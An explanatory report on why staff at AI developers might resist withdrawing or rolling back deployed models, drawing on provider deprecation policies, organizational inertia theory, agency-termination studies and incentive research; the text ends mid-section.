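# Internal resistance to retiring or rolling back deployed AI models

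## What withdrawing a deployed model involves, and who has a stake in keeping it

Developers of large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, regularly take models out of use, usually because a newer model is ready and the old one occupies hardware. Occasionally a deployed model proves faulty, and the developer has to decide whether to remove something that customers pay for and that its own staff have built their work around. Those staff might delay or block the decision. Such internal resistance matters for AI safety because, as *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) argues, testing before release will not catch every danger. When testing misses one, the remedy is to restrict the model or withdraw it.

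Withdrawal means taking a deployed model, or part of what it can do, out of use for any reason. A constituency is a group that benefits from a model's continued use and can influence the decision to withdraw it. A constituency is internal if its members work for the developer and external otherwise, as with customers or cloud companies that resell the model.

### How a model reaches its users, and what happens when access ends

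A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that runs on servers with specialized chips. People can use the same weights through several channels.

In a chat product, most people use whatever model the company has set as the default. GPT-5 became the default for everyone logged in to ChatGPT in 2025, and paying users could pick a slower variant from a menu, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Software developers instead use an API (application programming interface), through which their programs send requests to a model by name. That name can refer to one fixed version, or it can be an alias that the company points at newer versions over time. Customers who rely on an alias can therefore lose a model without any announcement that it has been retired. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) traced one alias at the Chinese developer DeepSeek that stayed in service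 for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases.

Partners also sell a developer's models or build on them. Google's cloud business sells models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Meta alongside its own Gemini family (*Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*), and smaller firms build models into their own products. Before Anthropic retired two Claude models in June 2026, the automation company Make warned its customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that workflows using those models would fail. The developer's own staff also use its models for coding, research and testing.

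When access ends, the servers stop running the model, but little happens to the model itself. A program that still requests a retired Claude model gets a 404 error, the code a browser shows for a missing web page, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Google often redirects such requests to a newer model, and ChatGPT similarly continues old conversations on a newer model. The developer uses the chips for other work. The weights may well survive. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released, and Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, caution against assuming that a model has been destroyed because access has ended. A developer that has kept the weights can, in principle, bring a retired model back if it is willing to provide the hardware.

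Access also doesn't end everywhere at once. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, but Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's cloud service Bedrock listed it until September 10, 143 days later. That gap is harmless for an aging model, but a similar gap would leave a faulty model in use after its developer had decided to withdraw it.

### Kinds of withdrawal

Deprecation is the announcement that a model will be shut off on a later date; until then it keeps working. Retirement is the permanent end of access, usually after a successor is available (OpenAI calls this "shutdown" or "sunset"). A rollback replaces the current version of a model with an earlier one. OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, and that June it rolled back a version of its small reasoning model o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected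 more flagged content. A pause is a temporary stop to a model's use, training or release.

Developers also have finer tools, which O'Brien and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, call deployment corrections. Their taxonomy applies to models that a developer serves from machines it controls, since nobody can recall weights that anyone may download. It has five classes:

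- User-based restrictions block particular users, or admit only approved ones. Anthropic's decision in July 2025 to revoke OpenAI's access to its API, which Abraham and Bucknall recount, was a restriction of this kind, though its grounds were contractual.
- Access frequency limits cap the volume of use, for example the number of prompts that a user can send in an hour.
- Capability or feature restrictions take away part of what the model does. A filter that stops outputs resembling malware or viral genome sequences is one.
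- Use case restrictions rule out certain applications, such as high-stakes ones like self-driving cars.
- Shutdown covers full removal from the market, cutting power to the servers, destroying the model and its associated data, and a moratorium on redeployment until an independent review approves it. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days.

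A developer can combine these. In one hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company discovers that people are running its model as an automated agent in a political destabilization campaign. It brings back an hourly cap on prompts but exempts customers it has already approved, such as emergency services. In another, attackers keep getting past a model's filters. The company considers leaving approved customers connected but concludes that attackers could hijack those customers' accounts. It removes the model for everyone until it has retrained its defenses, which would count as a pause.

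The milder classes can reduce internal resistance by offering a compromise. A product manager who would fight a removal may accept a filter. O'Brien and colleagues lay out the whole range partly to make it easier to act as a precaution. The risk is that a company adopts a filter when the fault requires removal.

O'Brien and colleagues also note that Tay and Galactica were withdrawn before anyone had built much on them, and warn that companies may become less willing to withdraw a model once it is built into many other products. The pressures they expect come largely from outside the developer: customers, shareholders, possibly regulators, and competitors who leave their own models running.

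Outsiders may never notice smaller corrections. Of the seven companies in Abraham and Bucknall's sample that run both an API and a chat product, none discloses which exact version its chat product is using at a given time. Any public record of withdrawals therefore overrepresents large or announced ones.

### How much notice providers give

OpenAI promises API users at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three for specialized variants and image models. Previews may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons, in which case the August 2026 version of its policy, *Deprecations*, offered "as much notice as reasonably possible." ChatGPT users can get less warning. In May 2026 OpenAI gave them thirty days' notice for GPT-4.5 and ninety for its reasoning model o3. Practice on the API does not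 always match the policy. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would leave the API on January 14, 2027. That is three months' notice, half the minimum for generally available models, and a user on the OpenAI community forum complained in a thread title of a shutdown "without required notice."

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model from the platforms it runs itself, and lately it has given almost exactly that. Claude Opus 4.5 got 60 days, from November 23, 2026 to January 22, 2027. Anthropic also lists a tentative earliest retirement date for each current model, about a year after its release.

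Google is harder to pin down. On its cloud platform, Google announces a stable model's retirement date once the next stable version is out, and it closes the model to new users a month before that date. It states no minimum notice alongside those rules, though Google's *Generative AI on Vertex AI deprecations* points to a minimum period in the cloud terms of service for the services listed there. The notice it has actually given varies a great deal:

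- Gemini 2.0 Flash had 103 days, from February 18 to June 1, 2026.
- On September 18, 2026 Google told users that its Gemini 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would stay available until further notice. It deprecated two of them, 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash, on November 2 and set December 1 as the date for redirecting their traffic, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of Google's announcements.
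- Google released Gemini 4 Argon on October 13, 2026 as its most capable model, deprecated it on December 1, and will redirect requests from December 15, nine weeks after release.
- Dates also move the other way. In September 2026 Google extended the life of an image model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, on its cloud platform from October 2026 to March 2027.

Partners that offer the models also set their own retirement dates. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, sets a retirement date 18 months after a model's general launch, but reserves the right to retire a model on shorter notice if it finds a security or compliance problem. Apart from exceptions like this one and OpenAI's, these policies cover planned retirements.

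### Routine retirement and withdrawal for a fault

A routine retirement and a withdrawal for a fault are very different events in terms of internal resistance, though they look alike from outside because the model stops answering in both cases.

In a routine retirement, the developer picks the date, a successor is already running, and most users have often moved to it. OpenAI has described batches of models it was retiring as having "declining usage," and Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones. A withdrawal for a fault may affect the model that most customers are using, and the replacement may be an older, weaker model, or there may be none. The timing depends on when someone finds the fault, colleagues may dispute that it is serious, and the developer has to admit the fault when it announces the withdrawal.

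A developer's record of retiring models quickly is weak evidence that it could withdraw its current best model at a week's notice. Ku and Siddiqui, using a census of 22 retirements at three providers, compute a median of about 16 months from release to retirement. Such a record shows that a developer can move customers to a newer product on a schedule it chooses.

Some cases fall between scheduled retirement and withdrawal over a fault. OpenAI rolled back o4-mini because of a fault, but doing so was easy because the version was only days old and the previous one was still available. A retirement can also lack a successor without anyone alleging a fault, as when OpenAI announced in March 2026 that its video model Sora 2 would leave the API and listed no replacement. And a developer that suspects a problem in an older model can simply wait for its scheduled retirement, in which case outsiders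 cannot tell which kind of withdrawal it was.

### Who inside the developer gains from a running model

O'Brien and colleagues expect the response to an incident to involve product teams, business operations, safety engineers and top executives. Several of the people who would have to withdraw a model therefore also have something to lose by it. The entries below are inferred from each group's responsibilities, not from a staff survey.

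| Group | Gains from the running model | Loses in a routine retirement | Loses in a rollback | Loses in a pause or removal for a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product managers | Usage, and credit for it | Little, if users accept the successor | The newest features and the credit for them | The core of the product, perhaps all of it |
| Sales | Contracts and renewals | Customers who use the migration to look at rivals | Deals that rest on the newer version | Revenue, and credibility with buyers |
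| Staff who use the model for research or coding | A daily tool and a fixed point of comparison | Comparability with earlier results | Behavior that their tools rely on | The tool itself, if the stop covers internal use |
| Partnership teams | Agreements with clouds and resellers | Time spent aligning calendars | Consistency between platforms | Goodwill of partners who must act at short notice |
| Infrastructure teams | A load they know how to serve | Almost nothing; they gain capacity | Time spent restoring an old version in a hurry | Stability, as traffic shifts to other models |

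Unlike other teams, infrastructure teams have reason to want old models gone, because the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in line with the number of models, Anthropic says. Google cited capacity in September 2026 when it limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them. Infrastructure teams are therefore natural advocates for routine retirement. They are less reliable advocates for withdrawing a faulty model, because the displaced users still need hardware, possibly for a model that would have to be brought back into service.

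Sales teams can sometimes arrange continued access to a retired model. OpenAI tells developers who want a model after its shutdown date to contact its sales team about buying dedicated capacity, so customers with enough money may be able to negotiate an exception. Research staff are probably better placed than the table suggests. Anthropic lists researchers' loss of access among the downsides of retirement, but a developer that keeps the weights can run a copy for its own employees, while outside researchers cannot run one themselves.

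None of this shows that anyone resists withdrawing a model. People with a stake in a model can still vote to withdraw it, or they can lack the authority to affect the decision.

### Five views of what keeps a faulty model in use

The inertia view is that organizations acquire defenders for whatever they run, so withdrawal gets harder with time and size. The incentive view is that people whose rewards depend on a product's success hide or discount reasons to end it. The turnover view, contrary to both, is that models lose value so quickly that developers retire them willingly. The dependence view is that withdrawal is difficult, but because of customers, users and rivals more than staff. The perception view is that faulty products stay in use because the organization does not recognize the fault.

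## The view that organizations acquire defenders for whatever they run

According to the inertia view, a model becomes harder for its developer to withdraw the longer it runs and the larger the organization around it grows. The argument is much older than commercial AI. Sociologists developed part of it to explain why companies change slowly, and political scientists developed the rest to explain why governments seldom close agencies and programs. The political scientists also counted closures over several decades, so their part can be checked against data.

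### Pressures against change

In the 1970s most researchers assumed that organizations adapt because managers notice changes in their surroundings and respond. Hannan and Freeman argued in *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977) that pressures against change are often so strong that much of the adjustment happens through competition, as some organizations fail and others with different structures replace them. The tendency of organizations to change their core arrangements more slowly than their surroundings change is called structural inertia.

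Hannan and Freeman listed four internal sources of inertia:

- Money already spent on plant, equipment and specialized staff, little of which transfers to other tasks.
- Incomplete information, since leaders never learn everything that happens in their own units.
- Internal politics, since reorganizing upsets the balance between units.
- The organization's own history, which leaves behind agreed ways of doing things.

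Internal politics is the source closest to resistance by a constituency. If the budget is fixed, any reorganization takes resources from some units and gives them to others. The losing units know right away what they stand to lose, while the benefits are spread across the whole organization and take time to arrive. The losers therefore have more reason to fight the change than anyone else has to support it. Withdrawing a faulty model fits this pattern well. A team that has built a coding product on the model loses months of work on the day of withdrawal, while the withdrawal prevents harm mostly to people outside the company.

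An organization's history gives units that would lose from a change better arguments against it. Once staff agree that a procedure is the proper one, a unit can defend it on principle without mentioning its own interest. This agreement also keeps some alternatives from being discussed at all.

The external pressures in the 1977 list are legal and financial barriers to entering or leaving a market, the cost of finding out what is happening outside the organization, and the loss of legitimacy when an organization departs from what its backers supported. Hannan and Freeman added a collective problem: a move that makes sense for one firm may stop making sense if all its rivals make it too. The theory therefore includes customers and competitors, and citing it for the claim that staff are the main obstacle to withdrawal leaves out these external pressures.

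### Why selection might favor inertia

Hannan and Freeman's 1984 article, *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change*, argues in four steps that inertia is a by-product of success.

1. Competition favors organizations that are reliable and accountable. A reliable organization delivers at a steady quality and on time. An accountable one can document how it used its resources and reconstruct how it reached its decisions.
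2. To be reliable and accountable, an organization has to reproduce its structure from day to day, with the same roles and routines even as individual people leave.
3. What makes a structure reproducible also makes it hard to change. People follow routines without deliberating, and they come to regard existing arrangements as simply how things are done.
4. Competition therefore favors organizations with high inertia.

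Hannan and Freeman also assumed that structures become more reproducible as an organization ages, and that larger organizations are more inert than smaller ones of the same kind. They held that reorganizing is dangerous in itself, because the organization loses some of the reliability it has built up and is, for a while, about as fragile as a new one.

On this account, inertia comes with the dependability that customers want. It would be risky to build software on models that a developer could drop in an afternoon, for any reason. The notice periods that OpenAI and Anthropic promise before retiring a model make them more dependable by slowing them down.

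Step 3 is the weakest. An organization can make change itself routine, as a hospital does when it rehearses evacuating a ward. A developer that retires several models a year has presumably worked out who writes the notices, moves the customers and frees the hardware. Those routines are also reproducible, and they make at least scheduled withdrawals easier.

Inertia in this theory is also relative, because a structure counts as inert when the organization changes it much more slowly than conditions around it change. The same company can therefore be inert in one setting and nimble in another. An AI developer that retires its models after about 16 months, the median in Ku and Siddiqui's census, moves quickly by the standards of banks or government departments, but faults can develop much faster. O'Brien and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, whose software lost it $440 million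 in under an hour in 2012. A company that needs a day to convene the right people is inert against a failure that fast, however often it ships new products.

The 1984 theory covers only an organization's core: its mission, form of authority, basic technology and broad marketing strategy. Hannan and Freeman used the example of a university, where lecturers change textbooks all the time without objection. Replacing a liberal arts curriculum with a vocational one would be extremely difficult, because the curriculum carries the university's identity and determines which departments get resources. Retiring a single version of a model looks more like changing a textbook, while withdrawing a company's flagship assistant with no successor would be closer to replacing the curriculum.

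### How one change spreads to other teams

The list of core features did not hold up well, because later researchers called a very wide variety of features core. *Cascading Organizational Change* (Hannan, Pólos and Carroll, 2003) replaced the list with a different test, under which a change is significant if it sets off many other changes.

In their model, an organization consists of units, some of which set rules for others. When one unit changes its arrangements, the existing practices of a unit below it may no longer comply, which is called an induced violation. Repairing that violation may cause another in a third unit, and the resulting chain is called a cascade. Some of the rules have been dormant for so long that everyone has forgotten them by the time a change elsewhere brings them back into force.

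Four quantities describe the process:

- The induction probability, *p*, is the chance that a change in one unit causes a violation in a unit directly below it. It is high in tightly coupled organizations.
- The centrality of a unit is the expected number of violations set off by a change that starts there.
- Viscosity is the average time a unit takes to repair one violation. (The image is of stirring honey rather than water.)
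- Intricacy is the average centrality of all the units in the organization.

A unit's centrality is a sum over all the paths that lead down from it. A one-step path adds *p*, a two-step path adds *p*², and so on. The expected total time that units spend reorganizing is viscosity multiplied by the centrality of the unit where the change began. If the change is equally likely to begin in any unit, intricacy replaces centrality in this formula.

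Suppose a developer has four teams. The model team runs the model, and the filter team maintains a filter tuned to the model's outputs. The coding team sells a programming assistant whose instructions depend on both the model and the filter, and the support team writes guides to the assistant. Now the model team replaces the model.

Two one-step paths lead down from the model team, one to the filter team and one to the coding team. Two more paths have two steps: model to filter to coding, and model to coding to support. One path has three steps and runs through all four teams. The model team's centrality is therefore 2*p* + 2*p*² + *p*³. Suppose each repair takes two weeks.

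| Team where the change starts | Centrality | Expected repair work if *p* = 0.5 | Expected repair work if *p* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 2*p* + 2*p*² + *p*³ | 3.3 team-weeks | 6.8 team-weeks |
| Filter | *p* + *p*² | 1.5 team-weeks | 2.9 team-weeks |
| Coding | *p* | 1.0 team-week | 1.6 team-weeks |
| Support | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average, all four equally likely | Intricacy | 1.4 team-weeks | 2.8 team-weeks |

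Raising *p* by 60 percent, from 0.5 to 0.8, more than doubles the work that follows from a new model, because the tighter coupling applies again at each step of a longer path. At 0.8 the expected number of violations is 3.4, more than the three teams below the model team, because a team may have to repair its work twice. The coding team does so when the filter changes after it has already adjusted to the model. At *p* = 0.5, the work would fall from 3.3 team-weeks to 2.5 if the coding team did not depend on the filter. If the company instead launched three more products tied directly to the model, the work would rise from 3.3 team-weeks to 6.3, so a model can become harder to withdraw as it succeeds.

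These are totals of work. The calendar time can be shorter, since teams can make repairs in parallel.

Nobody in the example objects to anything. Hannan and colleagues name four kinds of process that delay change, including interest-group politics, but deliberately model only the structural kind. So a developer might take weeks to withdraw a model even if every employee wanted it gone. An outsider who saw only the delay could not tell whether the coding team had fought to keep the model. Slow withdrawal is evidence of inertia in the broad sense, but showing that the model had defenders requires further evidence, such as meeting minutes or testimony.

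Hannan and colleagues note that an organization in the middle of a cascade may consider undoing the original change but often finds it extremely difficult to return to its earlier state. If a developer rolls a model back within days, most teams have not yet adapted to the new version and have little to undo. After two months they have adapted, and bringing back the old model starts a second cascade. The difficulty of a rollback should therefore rise steeply in the first weeks after a release and then level off.

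Hannan and colleagues also derive an effect on survival. Units busy with repairs miss opportunities, which leaves the organization with fewer resources and makes it more likely to fail. Before Hewlett-Packard spun off Agilent Technologies, its chief executive warned the units involved to "keep the plane flying" during the reorganization. The added risk grows with the product of intricacy and viscosity, which would give executives a sound reason to hesitate before a large change.

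The evidence for this last part is mixed. Studies of many industries find that the risk of failure jumps when an organization makes a major change, but they generally find that it then declines, whereas the theory predicts that it rises until the reorganization is over. Hannan and colleagues suspect that the studies are flawed because they record the first change but not the end of the cascade. They may be right, but this was a proposal for better studies, not a result. The model also assumes for convenience that *p* is the same for every pair of connected teams, which is surely false of a real AI company.

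### How agencies and programs acquire defenders

Anthony Downs's *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967) assumes that officials are at least partly self-interested and argues that they benefit when their bureau grows. Growth gives a bureau's leaders more power, income and prestige, attracts ambitious recruits, and eases internal conflict because one section can gain without another losing. When growth slows, ambitious officials tend to leave, and those who remain care more about security and are warier of change.

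According to Downs, bureaus also have territory. Each has a policy heartland that it alone controls, surrounded by zones where it shares influence with others, and it reacts strongly when a rival moves toward the heartland. To survive, a bureau has to keep convincing some group with influence over resources that its services are worth having. Older bureaus are good at this, partly because their leaders will change the bureau's purpose if that keeps it running. Downs concluded that the best time to kill a bureau is as soon as possible after its creation.

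Eugene Bardach, in *Policy Termination as a Political Process* (1976), asked why politicians so rarely try to end a policy. He argued that the people who design a policy usually build it to last, and that those whose livelihoods depend on it fight brutally when someone threatens it. He added that politicians dislike admitting that an earlier decision was a mistake, and that politics rewards them much more for starting things than for stopping them. Bardach expected termination to become easier after a change of administration, when the new officials have no attachment to what their predecessors set up.

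Peter deLeon's *Public Policy Termination* (1978) sorted the obstacles to ending a policy into six groups: reluctance to think about endings, the permanence designed into institutions, their capacity to adapt when attacked, coalitions against termination, legal obstacles, and the high cost of starting a replacement. The coalitions correspond to what this literature calls constituencies, and deLeon expected groups inside and outside an agency to join forces. In an AI company, the equivalent would be a sales team that brings its largest customer's complaint to a meeting about withdrawing a model.

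DeLeon also ranked the things governments try to end by how difficult they are to end. Functions, such as defending the country or insuring the old, are the hardest, followed by organizations, policies, and individual programs. Greasley and Hanretty (2016), who place deLeon among the early contributors to this research, also distinguish ending an agency from ending a policy. The ranking fits AI quite well. A model version is near the bottom, and the function it performs, such as answering the public's questions or writing a customer's code, is at the top.

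However, an AI developer is not a bureau in Downs's sense. Downs was writing about organizations that don't sell their output on a market, which makes their performance hard to judge, whereas a developer has sales figures. Its staff can also usually move to the successor model and keep their areas of responsibility, so a product team may defend its product fiercely and still be happy to see the old model retired.

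### How often agencies actually end

Claims about the near-immortality of agencies are testable, and two counts gave very different answers.

Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) traced 175 agencies that existed in US executive departments in 1923 and found that 148 of them, or 85 percent, still existed in 1973, after a period that included the Depression and a world war. Kaufman concluded that agencies are not immortal but are very durable.

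Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, objected to Kaufman's sample. An agency founded in 1930 and abolished in 1950 appears in neither of Kaufman's two snapshots, so the method tends to miss short-lived agencies. Kaufman also left out agencies outside the executive departments, which may be less secure. Lewis instead used the US government's manual to list 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and followed each one year by year. By the end of 1997, 251 no longer existed. The article gives this as 62 percent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 percent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

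| | Kaufman | Lewis |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies followed | 175 existing in 1923 | 426 created from 1946 to 1997 |
| Where they sat | Executive departments only | Inside and outside the departments |
| Method | Second look in 1973 | Yearly record to the end of 1997 |
| Ended | 27 (15 percent) | 251 (59 percent) |
| Approximate yearly risk of ending | 1 in 300 | 1 in 26 |
| Left out | Agencies created after 1923 and gone by 1973 | Agencies created before 1946 |

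The yearly risks are rough calculations from the two sets of totals. They are worth having because the periods differ in length, and they make the gap look larger: agencies in Lewis's data ended more than ten times as often. Part of this is a real difference between the groups. Kaufman's agencies had already survived long enough to be around in 1923, while Lewis caught his from birth, including some that Congress had set up to be temporary. (Leaving the temporary ones out did not change his results.)

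Definitions also explain some of the gap. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if the government abolished it along with its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed at once. In the second case, many of the staff and some of the work continued elsewhere. Both kinds happened around 1995. Congress abolished the Bureau of Mines and most of its functions. The National Biological Service also ceased to exist, but most of its staff and functions moved to the US Geological Survey. Lewis accepts that the federal government rarely gives up an activity, as one would expect from deLeon's ranking.

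Lewis refutes the claim that agencies hardly ever end, but his analysis of which ones ended suggests that defenders matter. An agency's risk of termination was about 67 percent higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office when it was created. When one party held both the presidency and Congress, the risk was about double, presumably because the agency's supporters no longer controlled a branch that could block the decision. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. Undoing a statute takes an act of Congress, and a statute also gives an agency allies on the committees that oversee it.

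The inertia view emphasizes size and age, but the evidence for these is weaker. Lewis expected larger agencies to be harder to close. His main measure of size was crude, since it recorded only whether an agency had its own line in the federal budget. The effect was in the expected direction but too weak to be reliable, and using actual budget size did not strengthen it. His method cannot show whether older agencies are safer, because it cancels out the baseline risk without estimating it. Lewis does report that Daniel Carpenter (2000) reanalyzed part of Kaufman's data and found that the risk of termination neither rose nor fell steadily with age.

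Agencies that perform badly can still have defenders. Lewis describes a scandal in 1950 and 1951 at the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender. Both parties agreed that outsiders had improperly influenced its loans. Republicans wanted to abolish the agency, while Democrats, who favored it, wanted to reorganize it under a single administrator. A product manager may similarly prefer adding a filter to a flawed model over removing it.

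British evidence is similar. *The Politics of Agency Death* followed UK executive agencies from 1989 to 2012 and found that missing performance targets was not associated with a higher risk of termination. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially when an agency was getting a lot of media attention. If AI companies work the same way, a fault alone may not get a model withdrawn until someone who did not launch it takes charge. This comparison is very uncertain, since a minister gains politically from undoing a predecessor's work and a new head of product may not.

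Long survival can also be explained without defenders. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) models politicians as learning from occasional failures whether an agency is any good. Because termination is irreversible and a replacement costs money, they may sensibly wait for more evidence even when nobody is lobbying them. This applies only partly to AI. A developer that keeps a model's weights can quickly restore it if the alarm turns out to be false, so irreversibility is a poor reason to leave a suspect model running. The cost of replacing the model is a better reason, particularly when no successor is ready.

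### The prediction about AI developers

In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues made a version of this argument about AI, warning that developers may grow less willing to withdraw models as dependence on them deepens. They expected dependence to deepen because more people would use the models, and for more sensitive purposes.

According to the same work, some dangers appear only after release, because researchers find new ways to get more out of an existing model, such as connecting it to tools or running it as an agent. These discoveries can come long after deployment, so a developer might learn that a model is dangerous just when the greatest number of other systems rely on it. Downs's advice to kill a bureau early would not help in that case, because nobody would have known early on that there was a reason to retire the model.

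O'Brien and colleagues also expected the reluctance to cause harm before any incident. A developer that stands to lose reputation and revenue, or that fears a breach of contract, may underinvest in ways to restrict a model, or may set the threshold for using them too high. There would then be no visible dispute over withdrawal, because the company would lack a good way to withdraw the model or the situation would not yet meet its threshold.

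The prediction fits the inertia view poorly in one respect. The pressure it describes comes mostly from outside the company, and O'Brien and colleagues do not predict that employees will resist. Linking the two requires assuming that as outsiders depend more on a model, the company hires people to serve them, and those employees become an internal constituency for keeping it. A developer with a thousand corporate customers has account managers and support engineers whose work, and perhaps bonuses, depend on keeping those customers content. This is plausible and close to what Downs described, but O'Brien and colleagues did not test it in their 2023 work, and they presented the prediction itself as a concern, without data.

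The available figures measure planned retirement. Ku and Siddiqui's median lifetime of 16 months rules out a crude version of the inertia view, in which models are never retired, roughly as Lewis's count did for government agencies. It also has a similar limitation. In most retirements, a successor takes over the model's work, much as a new board took over the work of the Interstate Commerce Commission when Congress closed it in 1995. A short median lifetime is therefore almost no evidence about whether developers would take away the function.

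A proper test of the inertia view would need to record, for each serious fault, when someone inside the company recognized it and when the company withdrew the model. It would also need the model's age, the number of teams that relied on it, the number of customers, and whether a successor was ready. The view predicts that after recognizing a fault, companies will take longer to withdraw models that more teams rely on, even when the faults are similarly severe and the models have similar numbers of customers. Release and retirement dates don't show when a fault was recognized or how many teams relied on the model, and that information is usually in a company's internal records. Studying only notorious models that lingered would repeat Kaufman's mistake and overstate how stubborn developers are, while studying only famous quick removals would understate it.

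Such data might well show that a model is hardest to retire or roll back in the middle of its life, when it is the company's best and everyone has finished building on it. A week-old model has few dependents, and an old one usually has a successor that most users have already moved to. The inertia view is probably right that resistance grows up to that middle point, but for AI models it also needs to explain what happens once a newer model arrives and the old one's defenders start to leave.

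## The view that people rewarded for a product's success will not end it

One product manager can keep a faulty model deployed by finding the fault first and saying nothing. According to the incentive view, people whose rewards depend on a product's success hide reasons to end it, or discount those reasons in their own minds. Economists have studied the hiding, mainly as a problem of pay, while psychologists and marketing researchers have studied the discounting, mainly in experiments where people decide whether to stick with an earlier choice.

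### Why it is expensive to pay for bad news

Companies often keep investing in products that they should know few people will buy. *Why Are Bad Products So Hard to Kill?* (Simester and Zhang, 2010) traces this to how companies pay managers. A product's manager knows more about its prospects than the people who set the manager's pay. If the company rewards only success, the manager will continue a product that will probably fail, because a small chance of a bonus is better than none. If the company wants such products stopped, it must also reward managers for stopping them.

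The size of that second reward depends on the first. Suppose a manager has privately found a serious fault in a deployed model. If the model stays up, it has a 10 percent chance of meeting its targets, which would earn the manager a $200,000 bonus. Keeping quiet is therefore worth $20,000 on average, and a manager who cares only about money will report the fault only for a reward of at least $20,000.

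The company could pay the $20,000, but that would weaken the bonus's purpose of making the manager work hard. Suppose, for example, that the manager can put in months of extra work, and will do so only if it raises expected pay by at least $50,000. Afterwards, only the manager learns whether the model is sound or faulty, which are equally likely. A sound model has a 60 percent chance of earning the manager the bonus with the extra work and a 20 percent chance without it. A faulty model left running has a 10 percent chance with the extra work and none without it.

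| Pay scheme | Expected pay with extra work | Expected pay without it | Gain from working | What the manager does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 bonus only | $70,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 | Works, and hides a fault |
| $200,000 bonus, $20,000 for reporting a fault | $70,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 | Would report a fault, but skips the extra work |
| $250,000 bonus, $25,000 for reporting a fault | $87,500 | $37,500 | $50,000 | Works, and reports a fault |

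A manager who skipped the work and ended up with a faulty model got nothing under the first scheme but collects $20,000 under the second, which weakens the motive to work. To restore that motive, the company has to raise the bonus to $250,000. But a bigger bonus also gives the manager more reason to stay silent about a fault, so the payment for reporting has to rise to $25,000. Simester and Zhang describe this dilemma, in which the company must either pay an even larger bonus for success or accept that some bad products will continue.

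In the example, honest reporting adds $17,500 to the manager's expected pay. Half the models are faulty, so the company pays an extra $35,000 for each fault reported. A company that expected to lose more than that by leaving a faulty model in service would gain by paying. The amount is trivial for a large AI developer, so if real cases were like this one, pay would be a poor explanation for why faulty models stay in service. But the company would count only its own losses, so it might not pay for reports of faults that mostly harm other people.

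Simester and Zhang also analyze how the timing of the information affects the decision, and here it makes a large difference. If the manager knew from the start whether the model was sound, a $125,000 bonus would be enough to get the extra work done on a sound model. The extra work would not be worth doing on a faulty one, and without it the manager would have no chance of a bonus to protect, so a token payment would get the fault reported. Testing before release can therefore make honest reporting cheap, whereas a manager who learns of a fault months after launch has already done the work and is waiting for the reward.

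### When the faulty product is popular

Simester and Zhang's bad products are ones that customers don't want, but customers can like a faulty AI model very much. A model might flatter its users, or help a few of them do something dangerous, and still meet every sales target. This makes the problem of rewarding people for a product's success considerably worse.

If the fault doesn't affect the model's popularity, the manager's chance of the $200,000 bonus is still 60 percent. A manager who stays silent can then expect $120,000, so the company must pay at least that much for a report. But a hard-working manager with a sound model can expect the same amount, so anyone could skip the work, report a fault and do just as well. Raising the bonus doesn't help, because the payment for reporting has to rise in proportion. No combination of the two payments gets both hard work and honest reports unless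 the company can check whether the fault is real.

How the company defines success therefore matters more than how much it pays. Usage targets, which come up again in the case of GPT-4o at OpenAI, would reward a manager for a popular model regardless of its faults. A bonus that depended partly on safety results would give the manager less reason to keep quiet about problems, provided someone else measured those results.

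The ability to check is also where the theory fits AI developers least well. The theory assumes that only the manager has the bad news. At a large developer, safety staff run their own tests, automated systems monitor outputs, and millions of users can complain, so a product manager can seldom keep a widespread fault secret for long. The manager may still have a good deal of influence over how others judge the fault, for example by calling it rare or nearly fixed.

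Companies can also use praise or penalties instead of cash. *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) reports that a former chief executive of Eastman Kodak told a class of senior executives that a team counted as a success when it rightly stopped investing in a product idea. He called one such project "the world's fastest failure." Praise costs less than a bonus, but if managers value it, it has the same side effect of consoling those whose products failed for lack of effort. Penalties for concealing a fault would avoid that side effect, but the company would have to prove that the manager knew about the fault.

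### Experiments on sticking with an earlier choice

People may also keep a failing product going without hiding anything, because they have persuaded themselves that it will recover. Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because of what has already gone into it.

The psychologist Barry Staw ran the founding experiment on escalation, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, in 1976. Business students played an executive at a struggling company who had to put $10 million of research money into one of two divisions. Half then saw five years of results in which the chosen division improved, and half saw it decline. Each student then divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Among students who had made the first choice themselves, those who saw a decline put 64.8 percent of the new money into their original division, compared with 46.0 percent for those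 who saw an improvement. The effect was weaker when Staw told students that somebody else had made the first choice, which is the basis for the claim that personal responsibility drives escalation.

Later researchers had trouble finding the effect. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) used Staw's case materials but changed the decision to one about advertising or product design. It made seven comparisons with 365 people in all. In the first, people with bad results reinvested 57.8 percent and people with good results 58.8 percent. Only two of the seven comparisons went in the direction Staw had found, and neither difference was statistically significant.

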